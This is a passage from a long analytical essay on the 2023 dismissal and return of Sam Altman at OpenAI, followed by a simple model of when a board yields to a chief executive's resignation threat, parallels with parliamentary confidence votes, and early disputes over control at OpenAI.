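Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer's shares are worth $1 million if Altman returns and the sale goes ahead, and $200,000 if he stays away and the company survives in a weakened state. Microsoft's package is worth $500,000 to her. She would much rather remain at OpenAI under Altman, but if the board refuses to have him back, she does better by leaving, so the directors have reason to believe her threat to leave. Without Microsoft's offer, she would probably have waited a few months to see how Shear performed.

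An employee's decision to sign also depended on what everyone else did. Each new signature made it likelier that those who stayed would have few colleagues left, so the letter became easier to sign as it grew. It is therefore poor evidence of how many people admired Altman. In *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, a 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, Toner named several motives, including the money from the share sale, attachment to the team and fear for the company. She added that some employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose his return. Toner has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is consistent with the fact that Murati gave Sutskever most of his material and then put her name at the top of the letter.

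The directors also came under legal pressure. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that, according to Toner, a company lawyer told them they would be breaching their duties if they did not resign and OpenAI fell apart. Toner called this an intimidation tactic. She was probably right to resist the argument, since the directors' duty was to the mission. But she made the same point to OpenAI's executives in a way that seems to have hurt her side. Sutskever testified that when the executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but not in these. Her answer is unlikely to have reassured employees who were deciding whom to follow.

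### What the directors say they were not told

Toner's 2024 interview is still the fullest public account from the directors' side. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. By her account, the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. He several times gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In October 2023, after Toner had co-written a paper that was more favourable to Anthropic than to OpenAI, he misled other directors to try to get her off the board. She said Altman had a harmless-sounding explanation for every incident, but the four directors who dismissed him eventually stopped believing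 what he told them.

Other witnesses have supported parts of this under oath. Shivon Zilis, a director until early 2023, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about learning of ChatGPT only after its release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Robertson and colleagues add that she was troubled by a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But she sent Altman a warm message of support just after his dismissal, so she does not seem to have been his enemy at the time.

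Murati gave the testimony that bears most directly on safety. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed releases for safety, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. McCauley also testified that Altman had misstated the lawyers' view, and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Separately, Microsoft had made an early version of GPT-4 available in India before the internal safety board had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led to the dismissal.

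OpenAI has mostly answered these claims as a group. When Toner's interview appeared, Taylor replied that the company was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. He cited the outside review and the fact that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Neither point addresses whether Altman told the board about his fund. OpenAI has a better defence on ChatGPT, which it released as a research preview built on a model that was already available. Hardly anyone there expected it to become famous. Toner herself has offered a fairly innocent explanation, telling the Swiss broadcaster SRF in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that the episode showed how fast these companies decide things under competitive pressure.

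Altman conceded in March 2024 that he should have handled his disagreement with a former director with more grace. He testified at the trial that the board had given him almost no justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyers challenged the quality of the evidence. Under their questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had taken the GPT-4 Turbo story from Murati without speaking to the lawyer concerned, and that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters.

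The trial did not settle who was right. Musk's unsuccessful claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and whether Altman had deceived his directors came up only as evidence of his character. Still, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati worked with him in different roles, and all four described him under oath as someone whose word they could not rely on. Their agreement is hard to attribute to one person's grudge, although Sutskever's account relied heavily on Murati's and so adds less than it first appears to.

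### What the outside review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm read more than 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people and finished in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs and kept the report private.

According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November accurately recounted the directors' decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that they acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). But WilmerHale found that they had hurried, without giving important stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. The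 firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last finding does not fully clear Altman, because a board is rarely obliged to dismiss anyone and is free to act on a loss of confidence even when nothing requires a dismissal. The published summary states that the directors gave their reasons honestly, but not whether Altman was in fact less than candid. It also does not discuss ChatGPT, the startup fund or the safety reviews individually.

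Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the work, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a harsh report would have cast doubt on that deal. The lawyers did not necessarily shade their findings, some of which help the old board, but Taylor and Summers decided how much to publish. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that the public never learned what the firm had found.

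### Whether it was a dispute about safety

WilmerHale concluded that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because trust between the directors and him had broken down. The firm found that the directors had not acted out of worry about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast the company was moving, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.

The directors' own accounts largely support this. Soon after the dismissal, a rumour spread that OpenAI had made an alarming breakthrough called Q* and that the board had panicked. Toner has called that "totally false", according to Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. No director has said that Altman insisted on releasing a model the board wanted to hold back, or that the board asked for a particular safety reform and was refused. Sutskever's document was mainly about lying and the mistreatment of executives, which could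 also get a chief executive dismissed from a company with no safety mission.

Yet the directors also felt misled about safety, both about how the company's safety processes worked and about whether models had been through them. A board that cannot believe what it hears about those processes can't tell whether they are adequate. Toner told SRF that the directors were not getting the information they needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing, and that their job was impossible without trust in the chief executive. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Altman's control over information had left the board with formal authority but little real authority.

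These accounts are compatible. The directors dismissed Altman because they had stopped believing him, not because they thought some product was dangerous. Their loss of trust mattered more than it would have elsewhere because the board's main job was to oversee a risky technology. It seems fairest to call this a dispute about candour in which safety was a large part of the stakes. It does not prove that a safety-minded board cannot restrain a commercial chief executive, since the board never tried to restrain Altman on a specific safety question.

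Because the directors had made no demand that Altman could grant, the two sides had little to negotiate except who would hold which job. If the board had spent the autumn demanding written confirmation of every safety review, for example, it would have had something more specific to hold out for. The reforms that followed the review may well have been worthwhile, but they were general improvements to governance, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a board committee on mission and strategy.

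### How to remove a chief executive

The law required hardly any of what follows. OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss their chief executive, and legally that was enough. But they lacked the support of the people whose cooperation they needed the following Monday morning, and most of the preparation for a dismissal is about securing that support.

A board should begin with written evidence that can survive a challenge. OpenAI's directors had 52 pages of documents, more than many boards would have. They could not use them, because much of what Sutskever had written was second-hand, he had not checked it with the people it described, and his main source was not prepared to stand behind it in public. When senior staff asked for reasons, the board could neither show them the material nor say where it came from. The directors would have done better to pick the three or four clearest incidents,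 confirm each with somebody who was present, and ask those people in advance whether they would repeat their accounts to their colleagues. If they had said no, the board would at least have known how weak its position was before it voted.

That file should also include Altman's side of the story. The directors put no allegations to him before they decided, and WilmerHale criticised them for it. Sympathetic employees could then see him as the victim of an ambush, and he could still tell a jury in 2026 that he had barely been given a reason. The directors could have called a meeting, put the incidents to him with a lawyer present, listened to his answers and voted the same afternoon. They might also have learned that some of their beliefs were wrong.

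Getting legal advice is the step the directors most clearly took. Toner said that their legal team was among the very few who knew beforehand. Lawyers can confirm that a board has the power to act, as this one had, but a board also needs advice about the week after the dismissal. When the company's lawyer told the directors that they would be breaking the law unless they resigned, they needed to already have a written opinion from their own counsel on what a nonprofit's directors owe to a business that is losing its staff. Nobody involved has said whether they had one. The company's lawyers are badly placed to write it because they work with the chief executive every day.

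The board had a successor ready, Murati, and praised her at length in its announcement, but this part of the plan failed fastest. She had agreed to take the post but had not committed to defending the dismissal, and the directors were relying on someone who had not made up her mind. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Documents from the trial complicate her account by indicating that she privately supported the decision at first, while also discussing Altman's return with him. According to Fortune (2026), he texted her that weekend to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied "Sam this is very bad".

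OpenAI's board then had to look for alternatives in the middle of the crisis. *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) describes Sutskever's testimony that the board even discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have made Dario Amodei chief executive. The merger did not happen, and within three days of the dismissal OpenAI had its third chief executive. Before voting, a board should ask its candidate to replace the chief executive whether she will explain the decision to the staff the next morning, and whether she would still do so if half of them threatened to leave. If she hesitates, the board should find another candidate or postpone the vote.

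The public explanation was probably the easiest thing to get right. WilmerHale judged the announcement accurate, but it gave far too little detail to persuade anyone. It made a serious accusation against a popular founder and gave employees no way to judge whether the accusation was fair. Other people supplied their own explanations, including the Q* rumour. According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati said at the trial that the board's process was untrustworthy and lacked transparency.

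The directors may have said little to protect their sources, spare Altman embarrassment and avoid a libel suit. But at least two of Toner's examples, ChatGPT and the startup fund, involved things that the directors themselves had not been told. They could have described both on the first afternoon without exposing anybody. This might not have changed many minds, and some employees would have thought the complaints petty, but it would have given the others a reason to wait.

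Boards still dismiss chief executives. When Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, the company gave no reason, as 中国企业家杂志 notes, but press reports soon suggested some. Within days, Musk, President Trump and several investors were calling for his return, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Industry ‘will be fine’ after Jensen Huang’s ouster from Nvidia*.

OpenAI's board did least on early contact with staff and funders. Fortune (2023) reported that the board had not consulted the company's largest investors. Microsoft alone had put in $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024), and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. The directors did not need Microsoft's permission, and asking for it would have undermined the independence the structure was meant to protect. But giving Nadella an hour's notice, with an explanation and a request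 to hire nobody for a week, would have had little downside. He might have refused, but without that contact he had good reason to think that Microsoft's investment was collapsing and that hiring the team was the way to save it.

The share sale was the most urgent subject to address with the staff. Employees needed to hear on the Friday whether it would still go ahead, and the board could have told them only if it had spoken to the buyers first. Waiting until the sale had closed would have been safer still, because employees who had already been paid for their shares would have had less to lose from a change of chief executive. But a man the directors did not believe in would then have stayed in charge for longer, and the plan to dismiss him might have leaked.

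### The reason for secrecy

Most of these steps involve telling other people, and the directors had decided to tell almost nobody. Lawler recounts Toner's explanation from 2024 that they thought Altman would do everything he could to undermine the board and stop the vote as soon as he had any inkling of their plans. Sutskever gave much the same reason for keeping his document from Altman.

The fear had some basis. Toner said Altman was already trying to remove her from the board that October, and Sutskever testified that he had once expressed support for the idea. If she had left, the four votes out of six for dismissal would have become three out of five. One new director friendly to Altman would then have produced a tie. Two weeks of careful consultation might well have ended without a dismissal, and perhaps with Toner off the board.

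This justifies secrecy before the vote, but it does not explain the silence afterwards. Once Altman was out, he could no longer prevent his dismissal, and the directors could have spent Friday afternoon giving examples, calling investors and meeting the staff with Murati beside them. They could have drafted the statement and the list of calls in secret before the vote. Sutskever, who took part in the process, later said that it was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, which seems a fair description.

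Suspending Altman might have avoided the problem. The board could have put him on paid leave for two or three weeks while an outside firm examined a short list of incidents. That would have kept him from blocking the inquiry and given him a chance to reply, and employees would have been waiting for the findings instead of reacting to a final decision. But he could still have rallied the staff from home, and an interim chief executive with a clear end date has little authority, so suspension was only somewhat more likely to work than dismissal.

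Even a faultless procedure might have failed, because Microsoft's interests, the employees' shares and Altman's popularity would have been the same. Better preparation could have given the directors more time, and the letter took only a weekend to organise. The directors' defeat was only partial. Altman returned without a seat on the board and had to accept an investigation, although he regained the seat less than four months later.

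Toner still supports the decision to dismiss Altman. When The Verge's Decoder podcast asked her in November 2026 whether she would do it again, she answered "of course" and added that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Her answer left open whether she would go about it in the same way. Asked whether Altman could be trusted, she said that people would be in a bad position if their hopes for the future depended on any one person being trustworthy.

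## How a single threat to resign works

OpenAI's directors learned how much harm losing their chief executive would do only after they had dismissed him. A board that faces a resignation threat has to estimate that harm in advance and compare it with the harm of giving the chief executive what she wants. A small model shows how this comparison works when she makes the threat once.

### When a board gives way

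The departure cost, L, is what the board expects the organisation to lose if the chief executive leaves, including staff, funding, time and any damage to the mission. The reform cost, c, is what the board believes it gives up by granting her demand. The leaving probability, q, is the chance, in the board's eyes, that she would leave if the board refused. A refusal therefore costs the board q × L on average, and a concession costs c. The board concedes when

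q × L > c

Suppose the directors think there is a 0.3 chance (q) that she leaves if they refuse. On whatever scale they use to compare money with the mission, they put the loss from her leaving (L) at 100 and what they give up by accepting the reform (c) at 20. Refusing then has an expected loss of 30, so the board concedes, even though the directors think she would probably stay. If c is 40, the board refuses. The board concedes when it believes the chance of her leaving is above c/L, which is 0.2 when c is 20 and 0.4 when c is 40.

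The refusal can still turn out badly. If she meant her threat, the directors lose 100 to avoid losing 40, and they would have conceded had they known. The board therefore has good reason to find out how serious she is, and a sincere chief executive has good reason to help. A compromise may also be possible. The directors would accept a loss of up to 30, so she could propose a smaller version of the reform in which they lose 25.

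The reform's merits affect the calculation only through c, the directors' net loss from adopting it. Directors with a duty to the mission should subtract a reform's safety benefit from its cost. If a testing rule would cost them 40 in delayed revenue but prevent harm they value at 30, c is 10. A chief executive can lower c by arguing for the reform on its merits, and doesn't need to threaten to resign if this brings c below zero.

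The same arithmetic applies to a chief executive who threatens to leave unless the board approves a risky release. Here c is mainly the extra danger the directors see in the release. If they think a founder is irreplaceable, they may approve the release even though they are right to fear it.

### When the chief executive would really leave

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chief executive values staying with the reform at 80, staying without it at 50, and leaving at 40. Her threat is a bluff, because she would stay even if the board refused. If a university job offer then raised the value of leaving to 60, she would stay only if the board agreed to the reform. If the offer raised it to 90, she would leave whatever the board decided, and the directors would gain nothing by conceding. The reform can keep her only if leaving is worth between 50 and 80 to her.

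If the directors could see these numbers, q would be either 0 or 1. A figure such as 0.3 reflects their ignorance, which a bluffer can exploit by making the same speech as somebody who means it. Directors should pay more attention to actions a bluffer would avoid, such as turning down a large bonus that depends on staying, or preparing a deputy to take over. Before she says anything, the chief executive should decide whether she would really prefer to leave. If the board calls her bluff, she stays in the job with less authority, and the directors will find her harder to believe next time.

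### What an outside offer is worth

Under the outside option principle, an outside option affects the final deal only if it is better than what the negotiator would get from the deal anyway. A good offer from elsewhere therefore doesn't always improve a negotiator's deal, though people often assume it does.

Suppose two equally patient partners can make 100 together and would otherwise split it evenly. If one of them could make 30 elsewhere, her partner can ignore that option, because he knows she would be foolish to give up 50 for 30. If she could make 60 elsewhere, he would have to offer her 60 to keep her, but no more. The conventional method gives her what she could make elsewhere and then splits the rest evenly, so she would get 65 in the first case and 80 in the second.

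Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested two predictions about how an outside option affects bargaining. The first came from treating the option as what a player receives if talks break down, then applying the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the gains from agreement. The second came from working out each player's best strategy in a model of the bargaining itself, which implies that the option is irrelevant unless a player would take it. The second predicted the outcomes better than the first.

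A chief executive should therefore gain very little from an outside job offer that she would not accept. If the board is already prepared to grant a modest reform that makes staying worth 65 to her, an outside job worth 60 adds nothing. If the job were worth 70, the board would have to improve its terms, but only until staying was worth about 70 to her.

Later experiments suggest this is only a rough guide. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Munighan, 1993) varied outside options together with the cost of delay, the risk that talks would end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and the outcomes were often inefficient. However, behaviour still tended to shift in the predicted direction when conditions changed. The principle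 therefore seems better at predicting which way an offer moves a negotiation than where it will end, and a board with poor alternatives may hold out for longer than it should.

How she got the offer can matter too. Morita and Servátka (2014) studied trade between a buyer and a seller in which the seller could invest in an outside option to improve his bargaining position. A purely self-interested seller should do so, but if the investment looks opportunistic, the buyer may become less well disposed towards him. Their results broadly supported this idea. A chief executive who seeks out job offers may raise q but still get less from the directors because they think less of her. Unsolicited offers, or savings that let her live without a salary, probably harm the relationship less.

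### Staking a government on a bill

Prime ministers can make a similar threat through a formal procedure, by declaring that a vote on a particular bill is also a vote on whether the government survives. Huber (1996), in *The Vote of Confidence in Parliamentary Democracies*, found such a procedure in 17 of the 18 democracies he examined, all but Iceland.

His main example is from Britain. On 22 July 1993 John Major's government asked the House of Commons to adopt its policy on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, with an exemption for Britain from the chapter on workers' rights. The opposition parties disliked the exemption, a group of Conservative rebels disliked the treaty, and together they defeated the motion. Major immediately called a vote of confidence in the same policy and announced that he would dissolve Parliament if he lost. Polls suggested that the Conservatives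 would lose any election heavily. The rebels backed him, and he won by 339 votes to 299.

Huber's model of the procedure has four stages. A cabinet minister proposes a bill. The parties or factions that keep the government in office then put forward their own versions, and existing policy stands unless they all agree on one. The prime minister either accepts the result or calls a confidence vote on any text she likes. If she calls a vote, each faction either accepts her text or brings down the government. If the government falls, existing policy stays and the faction is hurt by losing the government.

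Solving the model starts with the last stage, where a faction will accept a text it dislikes as long as losing the government would be worse. The prime minister can therefore choose the text she likes best that every faction would accept. In the terms used for the chief executive, q is 1, so a faction that would lose 100 if the government fell will accept a text that means a loss of up to 100. The board in the earlier example, which put q at 0.3, would accept a loss of at most 30.

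The procedure influences policy even when the prime minister does not invoke it, because members of parliament can foresee what she would do and adopt something close to it beforehand. Huber argues that factions bring about a confidence vote when they gain with their own voters by first publicly demanding a different policy, and that severe disagreement alone does not lead to one. Hönnige and Cleophas, in *Rules and Preferences*, mention later explanations for when prime ministers use the procedure, including re-election prospects and differences in countries' majority rules.

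Much of this also applies to a chief executive. If her board knows that she cares strongly about outside testing, it may pay for the testing before she mentions leaving. Some directors might prefer her to make the threat, so that they can tell investors they resisted an expensive reform until they had no choice. Like a prime minister, she does best with a text that the board can adopt unchanged.

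The main difference is that a prime minister who loses the vote has to leave office, whereas a chief executive whose threat fails can stay in the job. France's Fourth Republic (1946–1958) had a similar problem. A plurality could defeat a bill, but only an absolute majority of members could defeat the government. As Huber notes, a prime minister could therefore make a policy a matter of confidence, lose the vote on it and remain in power. The Fifth Republic corrected this flaw. Chief executives have no such rule, so they have to persuade the board that they would really leave.

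The prime minister in Huber's model also knows exactly what each faction will accept. She can always find a text that will pass, so the personal consequences of losing office do not affect her decision to call a vote. A chief executive, however, has to guess the directors' estimates of L and c. She may ask for too much and have to leave, so the personal consequences should weigh heavily in her decision. Huber (2001), in *Cabinet Decision Rules and Political Uncertainty in Parliamentary Bargaining*, later examined cases in which party leaders lack this kind of information about one another.

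The prime minister also has the final say over the text, whereas a board can avoid voting on the chief executive's text by amending it, adjourning the meeting or dismissing her before she resigns. Board members also have less to fear personally, because directors normally keep their seats when a chief executive leaves, although three of OpenAI's did not in 2023.

A parliament's power to pass a motion of no confidence gives it limited influence over policy. According to Huber, members cannot credibly threaten such a motion to get a better bill if they prefer what the prime minister is offering to her fall, because the motion removes the government without changing any policy. Dismissing a chief executive has the same limitation, as OpenAI's directors discovered after removing Altman without having asked him for anything specific. A board is better suited to adopting a safety rule itself and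 making clear that it will dismiss a chief executive who does not carry it out.

### Leaving the organisation to someone less careful

If a chief executive resigns because she wants more safety, the board may replace her with somebody less careful. The organisation could then end up further from what she wanted than if she had stayed and lost the argument. Most people who threaten to resign don't face this risk. The directors can see it, so they have reason to doubt that she would go.

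Suppose the chief executive cares only about how cautious the organisation is. She rates it at 80 with the reform, 50 without it, and 30 under her likeliest successor. However strongly she feels, she will stay if the board refuses, and a board that understands her will put q, the probability that she resigns if refused, close to zero. Her concern for safety makes her threat less believable, because resigning would leave the organisation less cautious. The threat would be credible only if she expected at least 20 points of other benefit from leaving.

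A commercially minded chief executive can usually resign without endangering their goals. In 2023, for example, Altman could have continued building powerful AI at Microsoft. A chief executive who wants to release models faster can therefore make a stronger threat to resign than one who is equally valuable to the board but more cautious.

The size of the difficulty depends on who would replace the chief executive. Suppose there is no good deputy, so the directors put the probability that she would resign if refused (q) at only 0.1, while the loss if she left (L) is 100. The expected loss from refusing her is 10. If she trains a deputy who shares her views on safety, the directors may believe that she could leave with a clear conscience, raising q to 0.5, while L falls to 40 because the organisation would cope better. The expected loss is now 20. With other numbers, the fall in L could outweigh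 the rise in q, but such a deputy would still limit the damage if she left.

James Thomson saw a similar reluctance to leave while working on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) called it the "effectiveness" trap. Officials who doubted the war kept quiet or gave way on one decision so that they would still have influence over the next. They stayed because they might be able to prevent a few bad things, and they would lose even that chance if they resigned.

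Thomson also described how the government accommodated dissenters. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. They asked him to put his case from time to time and felt better for having heard it, but the escalation went on. Thomson admits that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. His essay is one insider's account of a government, but a chief executive can usefully ask herself what she has changed in the past year by staying. If the answer is very little, she may have overvalued staying without the reform. Directors who always listen to her politely and then approve the launch may be treating her much as Ball's colleagues treated him.

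Thomson thought officials were more reluctant to resign in systems like that of the United States, where ministers had no seat in parliament to return to. A chief executive who would keep a board seat after resigning can continue to argue from there, so leaving does less harm to the cause. Anthropic's arrangements may have the opposite effect, since only its continuing founders vote on how to use the founders' share.

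In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are dissatisfied with a group can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by persuasion, which he called voice, as Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* explains. Exit frees them from complicity in what the group does, and it can signal that something is wrong. Voice is often harder and more stressful. A threat to resign combines the two, because it is an attempt to persuade that relies on the possibility of exit.

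In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach treats exit as costly and lets an organisation's leaders prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Voice, the capacity to help set policy, is also costly, but it gives members a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. By that logic, a chief executive whose only influence is that she might leave can expect the smallest concession that will keep her. To get more, she also needs to help draft the reform.

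The first reply is that her departure would inform the public. Regulators, customers and employees may take a warning more seriously from someone who gave up the top job to make it. Their pressure could make the organisation more cautious, and L is higher for a board that fears the publicity. But this works only if she can explain why she left. Confidentiality agreements may stop her from describing the model or test result that worried her, and people will learn almost nothing from a vague statement about differences over direction.

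She might also take staff with her. Their departure would slow the organisation down, and the group could continue its work somewhere more careful. This can both make leaving attractive and raise L. But the people most likely to follow her are those who agree with her about safety, so the organisation would lose the staff who were restraining it. If they start a rival developer, they may also add to the competition that makes everyone hurry. The reply is strongest when the organisation could not easily continue without those people, and weakest when it would replace them with less cautious ones.

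The last reply is that she may refuse to be complicit. Some people will not run an organisation that does certain things, even if someone worse would do them instead. This reply makes her threat more credible than the others do because it does not depend on her departure having good results. A board that knows she has such a limit, perhaps because she left a previous job over something similar, should expect her to resign if it is crossed. The reply suits grave matters, such as releasing a model that its own testers think could help somebody build a weapon. Hardly anyone would believe that a chief executive would resign on principle because the safety budget was 10% rather than 12%. Critics may object that she is putting her own conscience ahead of people she could have protected by staying.

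### Choices in making the threat

A chief executive who has decided she would leave still has to choose how to tell the board. Each choice can change q, L or c, often more than one, and some choices can make a good threat worse.

**Private or public.** If she makes the threat privately, the directors can adopt the reform as if it were their own idea, which keeps c low. But q is also low because nobody else will know if she backs down, and the board may just leave the matter off the next agenda. A public threat raises q because she would look foolish if she stayed without getting the reform. It may also raise L if employees and customers rally to her.

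Making a threat public can make a board less willing to concede, because directors who give way in public show everybody that pressure works on them. Suppose that going public doubles q from 0.3 to 0.6 but raises c from 20 to 65. With L still at 100, qL rises from 30 to 60, but a board that would have conceded in private now refuses because qL is less than c. Huber notes that prime ministers may similarly make concessions to avoid confidence votes, which attract front-page coverage, often unfavourable, and can suggest that the government lacks a majority for its policy. It is usually better for a chief executive to begin in private, since they can go public later but cannot take back a public ultimatum.

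A chief executive's threat to resign is stronger if colleagues would leave with her. A board that could replace her within a few months may put its loss from her departure (L) at only 40, but at 100 if the heads of research and security would go too. Suppose the board sees a 0.3 chance (q) that she would carry out the threat, and would lose 20 by accepting the reform she wants. Her threat fails if she acts alone, because the board's expected loss from refusing is only 12, and succeeds with her colleagues, because that loss rises to 30. Colleagues may also raise q by making each other's threats more believable, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, when each new signature made the next one easier.

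A coalition can lose members, though. The board may offer the head of research the computing power he has wanted for years, and if he drops out, the directors know that L is lower than she claimed. Murati privately supported Altman's dismissal, but within days her name was at the top of the staff letter. Asking colleagues to join also risks a leak, and directors may see a joint ultimatum as management trying to take over the board's powers, which raises c.

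According to Huber, prime ministers in Finland, Italy, Spain and Sweden need the cabinet's formal support before calling a confidence vote. A chief executive could likewise ask her colleagues to agree to a written demand before she takes it to the board. If they hesitate, she learns of their doubts before the directors do. In a dispute over safety, she should also consider who ought to stay behind, because she may not be able to responsibly carry out a threat that would remove every careful manager.

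If her threat has no deadline, directors can keep promising to study the proposal, and she may drift into the position that Thomson described. A deadline makes it clear when delay has become refusal. She can raise q further by handing over a letter of resignation that takes effect on that date unless the board has adopted the reform. This is the nearest she can get to a confidence vote, though the board could still persuade her to withdraw the letter.

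The length of the deadline also matters. A six-month deadline gives the board time to recruit a successor and reassure investors, which lowers L. If it has only two days, the board may be unable to find out what the reform involves, and directors who don't know the reform's cost may reasonably assume it is high.

A very short deadline can also keep the chief executive from learning how serious the board's objections are. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, by Wickelgren, shows that a seller can do worse by having an outside option. A buyer who values the goods little would normally show it by delaying his reply. If the seller might break off and sell elsewhere, the buyer is less able to do this, and buyers who value the goods highly no longer always accept at once. A board's situation is not quite the same, but something similar could happen. A board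 that sees serious drawbacks in a reform might show this by taking several weeks over it. If the chief executive threatens to leave on Friday, the board can't do that, and she can't tell whether the directors refused because the drawbacks were too great or because they hoped to get a smaller reform.

The deadline is hardest to handle when it falls during useful talks. The directors may doubt the next date if she extends it, but keeping to it may mean she leaves shortly before they would have agreed. She can reduce both risks by tying the date to something outside her control, such as the planned launch of the model in dispute, and by stating beforehand what progress would justify an extension.

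Each extra demand adds to c, the board's loss from agreeing. If the board would accept a loss of up to 30, it will agree to a testing rule with a loss of 20, but not to that rule together with a research budget that adds 15. A long list also tends to lower q, the probability the directors assign to the chief executive resigning if they refuse, because they will doubt that she would leave over the fifth item. They may grant the two demands that add least to c, announce that they have compromised, and leave her to decide whether the rest is worth resigning over.

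Prime ministers combine demands by putting them into one text with one vote. In March 1995 Italy's Lamberto Dini faced more than 150 amendments to a package of austerity measures. After several expensive ones had passed, he called a confidence vote on a version that left them out, and won. In December 1957 the French prime minister, Félix Gaillard, staked his government on a single motion to adopt specified articles of the budget with two named amendments and exclude all the others. A chief executive who needs two reforms because neither works without the other should likewise present them as one resolution.

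The risk of a single demand is that the board grants it to the letter and nothing changes. A chief executive who asks only for outside testing may get testers who see the model a day before launch and report to the sales department. She would do well to spend most of her effort on the wording, and on choosing a demand she would still think worth resigning over if the board refused it the next day.

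## Threats to leave at AI organisations

There seems to be no well-sourced public case of a sitting chief executive of an AI organisation threatening to resign to obtain a safety reform, though it may have happened in private. Dario Amodei's demand came closest. In 2020 he made a veto for the safety team one of his conditions for staying at OpenAI, but he was its vice-president of research, not its chief executive. Demis Hassabis wanted independent governance for DeepMind while he was its chief executive, but it is unclear whether he ever threatened to leave. In the other cases, which are less similar, someone threatened to leave over a different issue, or the pressure came from a funder, investors or staff.

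### Elon Musk's demands at OpenAI, 2017–18

In 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, was negotiating with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever over a for-profit company, because all four thought a nonprofit could not raise enough money to compete with Google. Much of the argument is preserved in emails that later became exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. According to OpenAI, Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In one email he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but expected this to change quickly as the board grew.

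On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that they feared the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI partly to stop anyone, including Hassabis, from gaining that kind of power. Musk replied that discussions were over. He said they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay.

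Musk was threatening to withdraw money rather than labour, but the logic was the same as that of a threat to resign. The others gave him the commitment to the nonprofit and dropped the for-profit plan for the time being, but they did not give him control. Early in 2018 he suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which could pay for the research. They declined, and he left the board that February. OpenAI's announcement mentioned a possible conflict with Tesla's work on AI. Years later, OpenAI said that Musk had withheld funding during the negotiations and that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had covered salaries in the meantime. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm anyway, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

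The dispute was about control, and each side had a safety argument for its position. Musk thought OpenAI would lose to Google without far more money, which he could supply. He also had a fair complaint that he might be paying for other people's start-up. Sutskever and Brockman thought that handing AGI to one man would defeat the organisation's purpose. If they believed that, the reform cost (c) of his main demand was very high, and even the certain loss of their largest donor was not enough to make them concede. Musk may also have overestimated the departure cost (L), since OpenAI found other money.

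### Two early threats that worked

Musk's influence on OpenAI also led indirectly to the next threat. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, which draws on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee and their contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs. Dario Amodei, who had joined in 2016, thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

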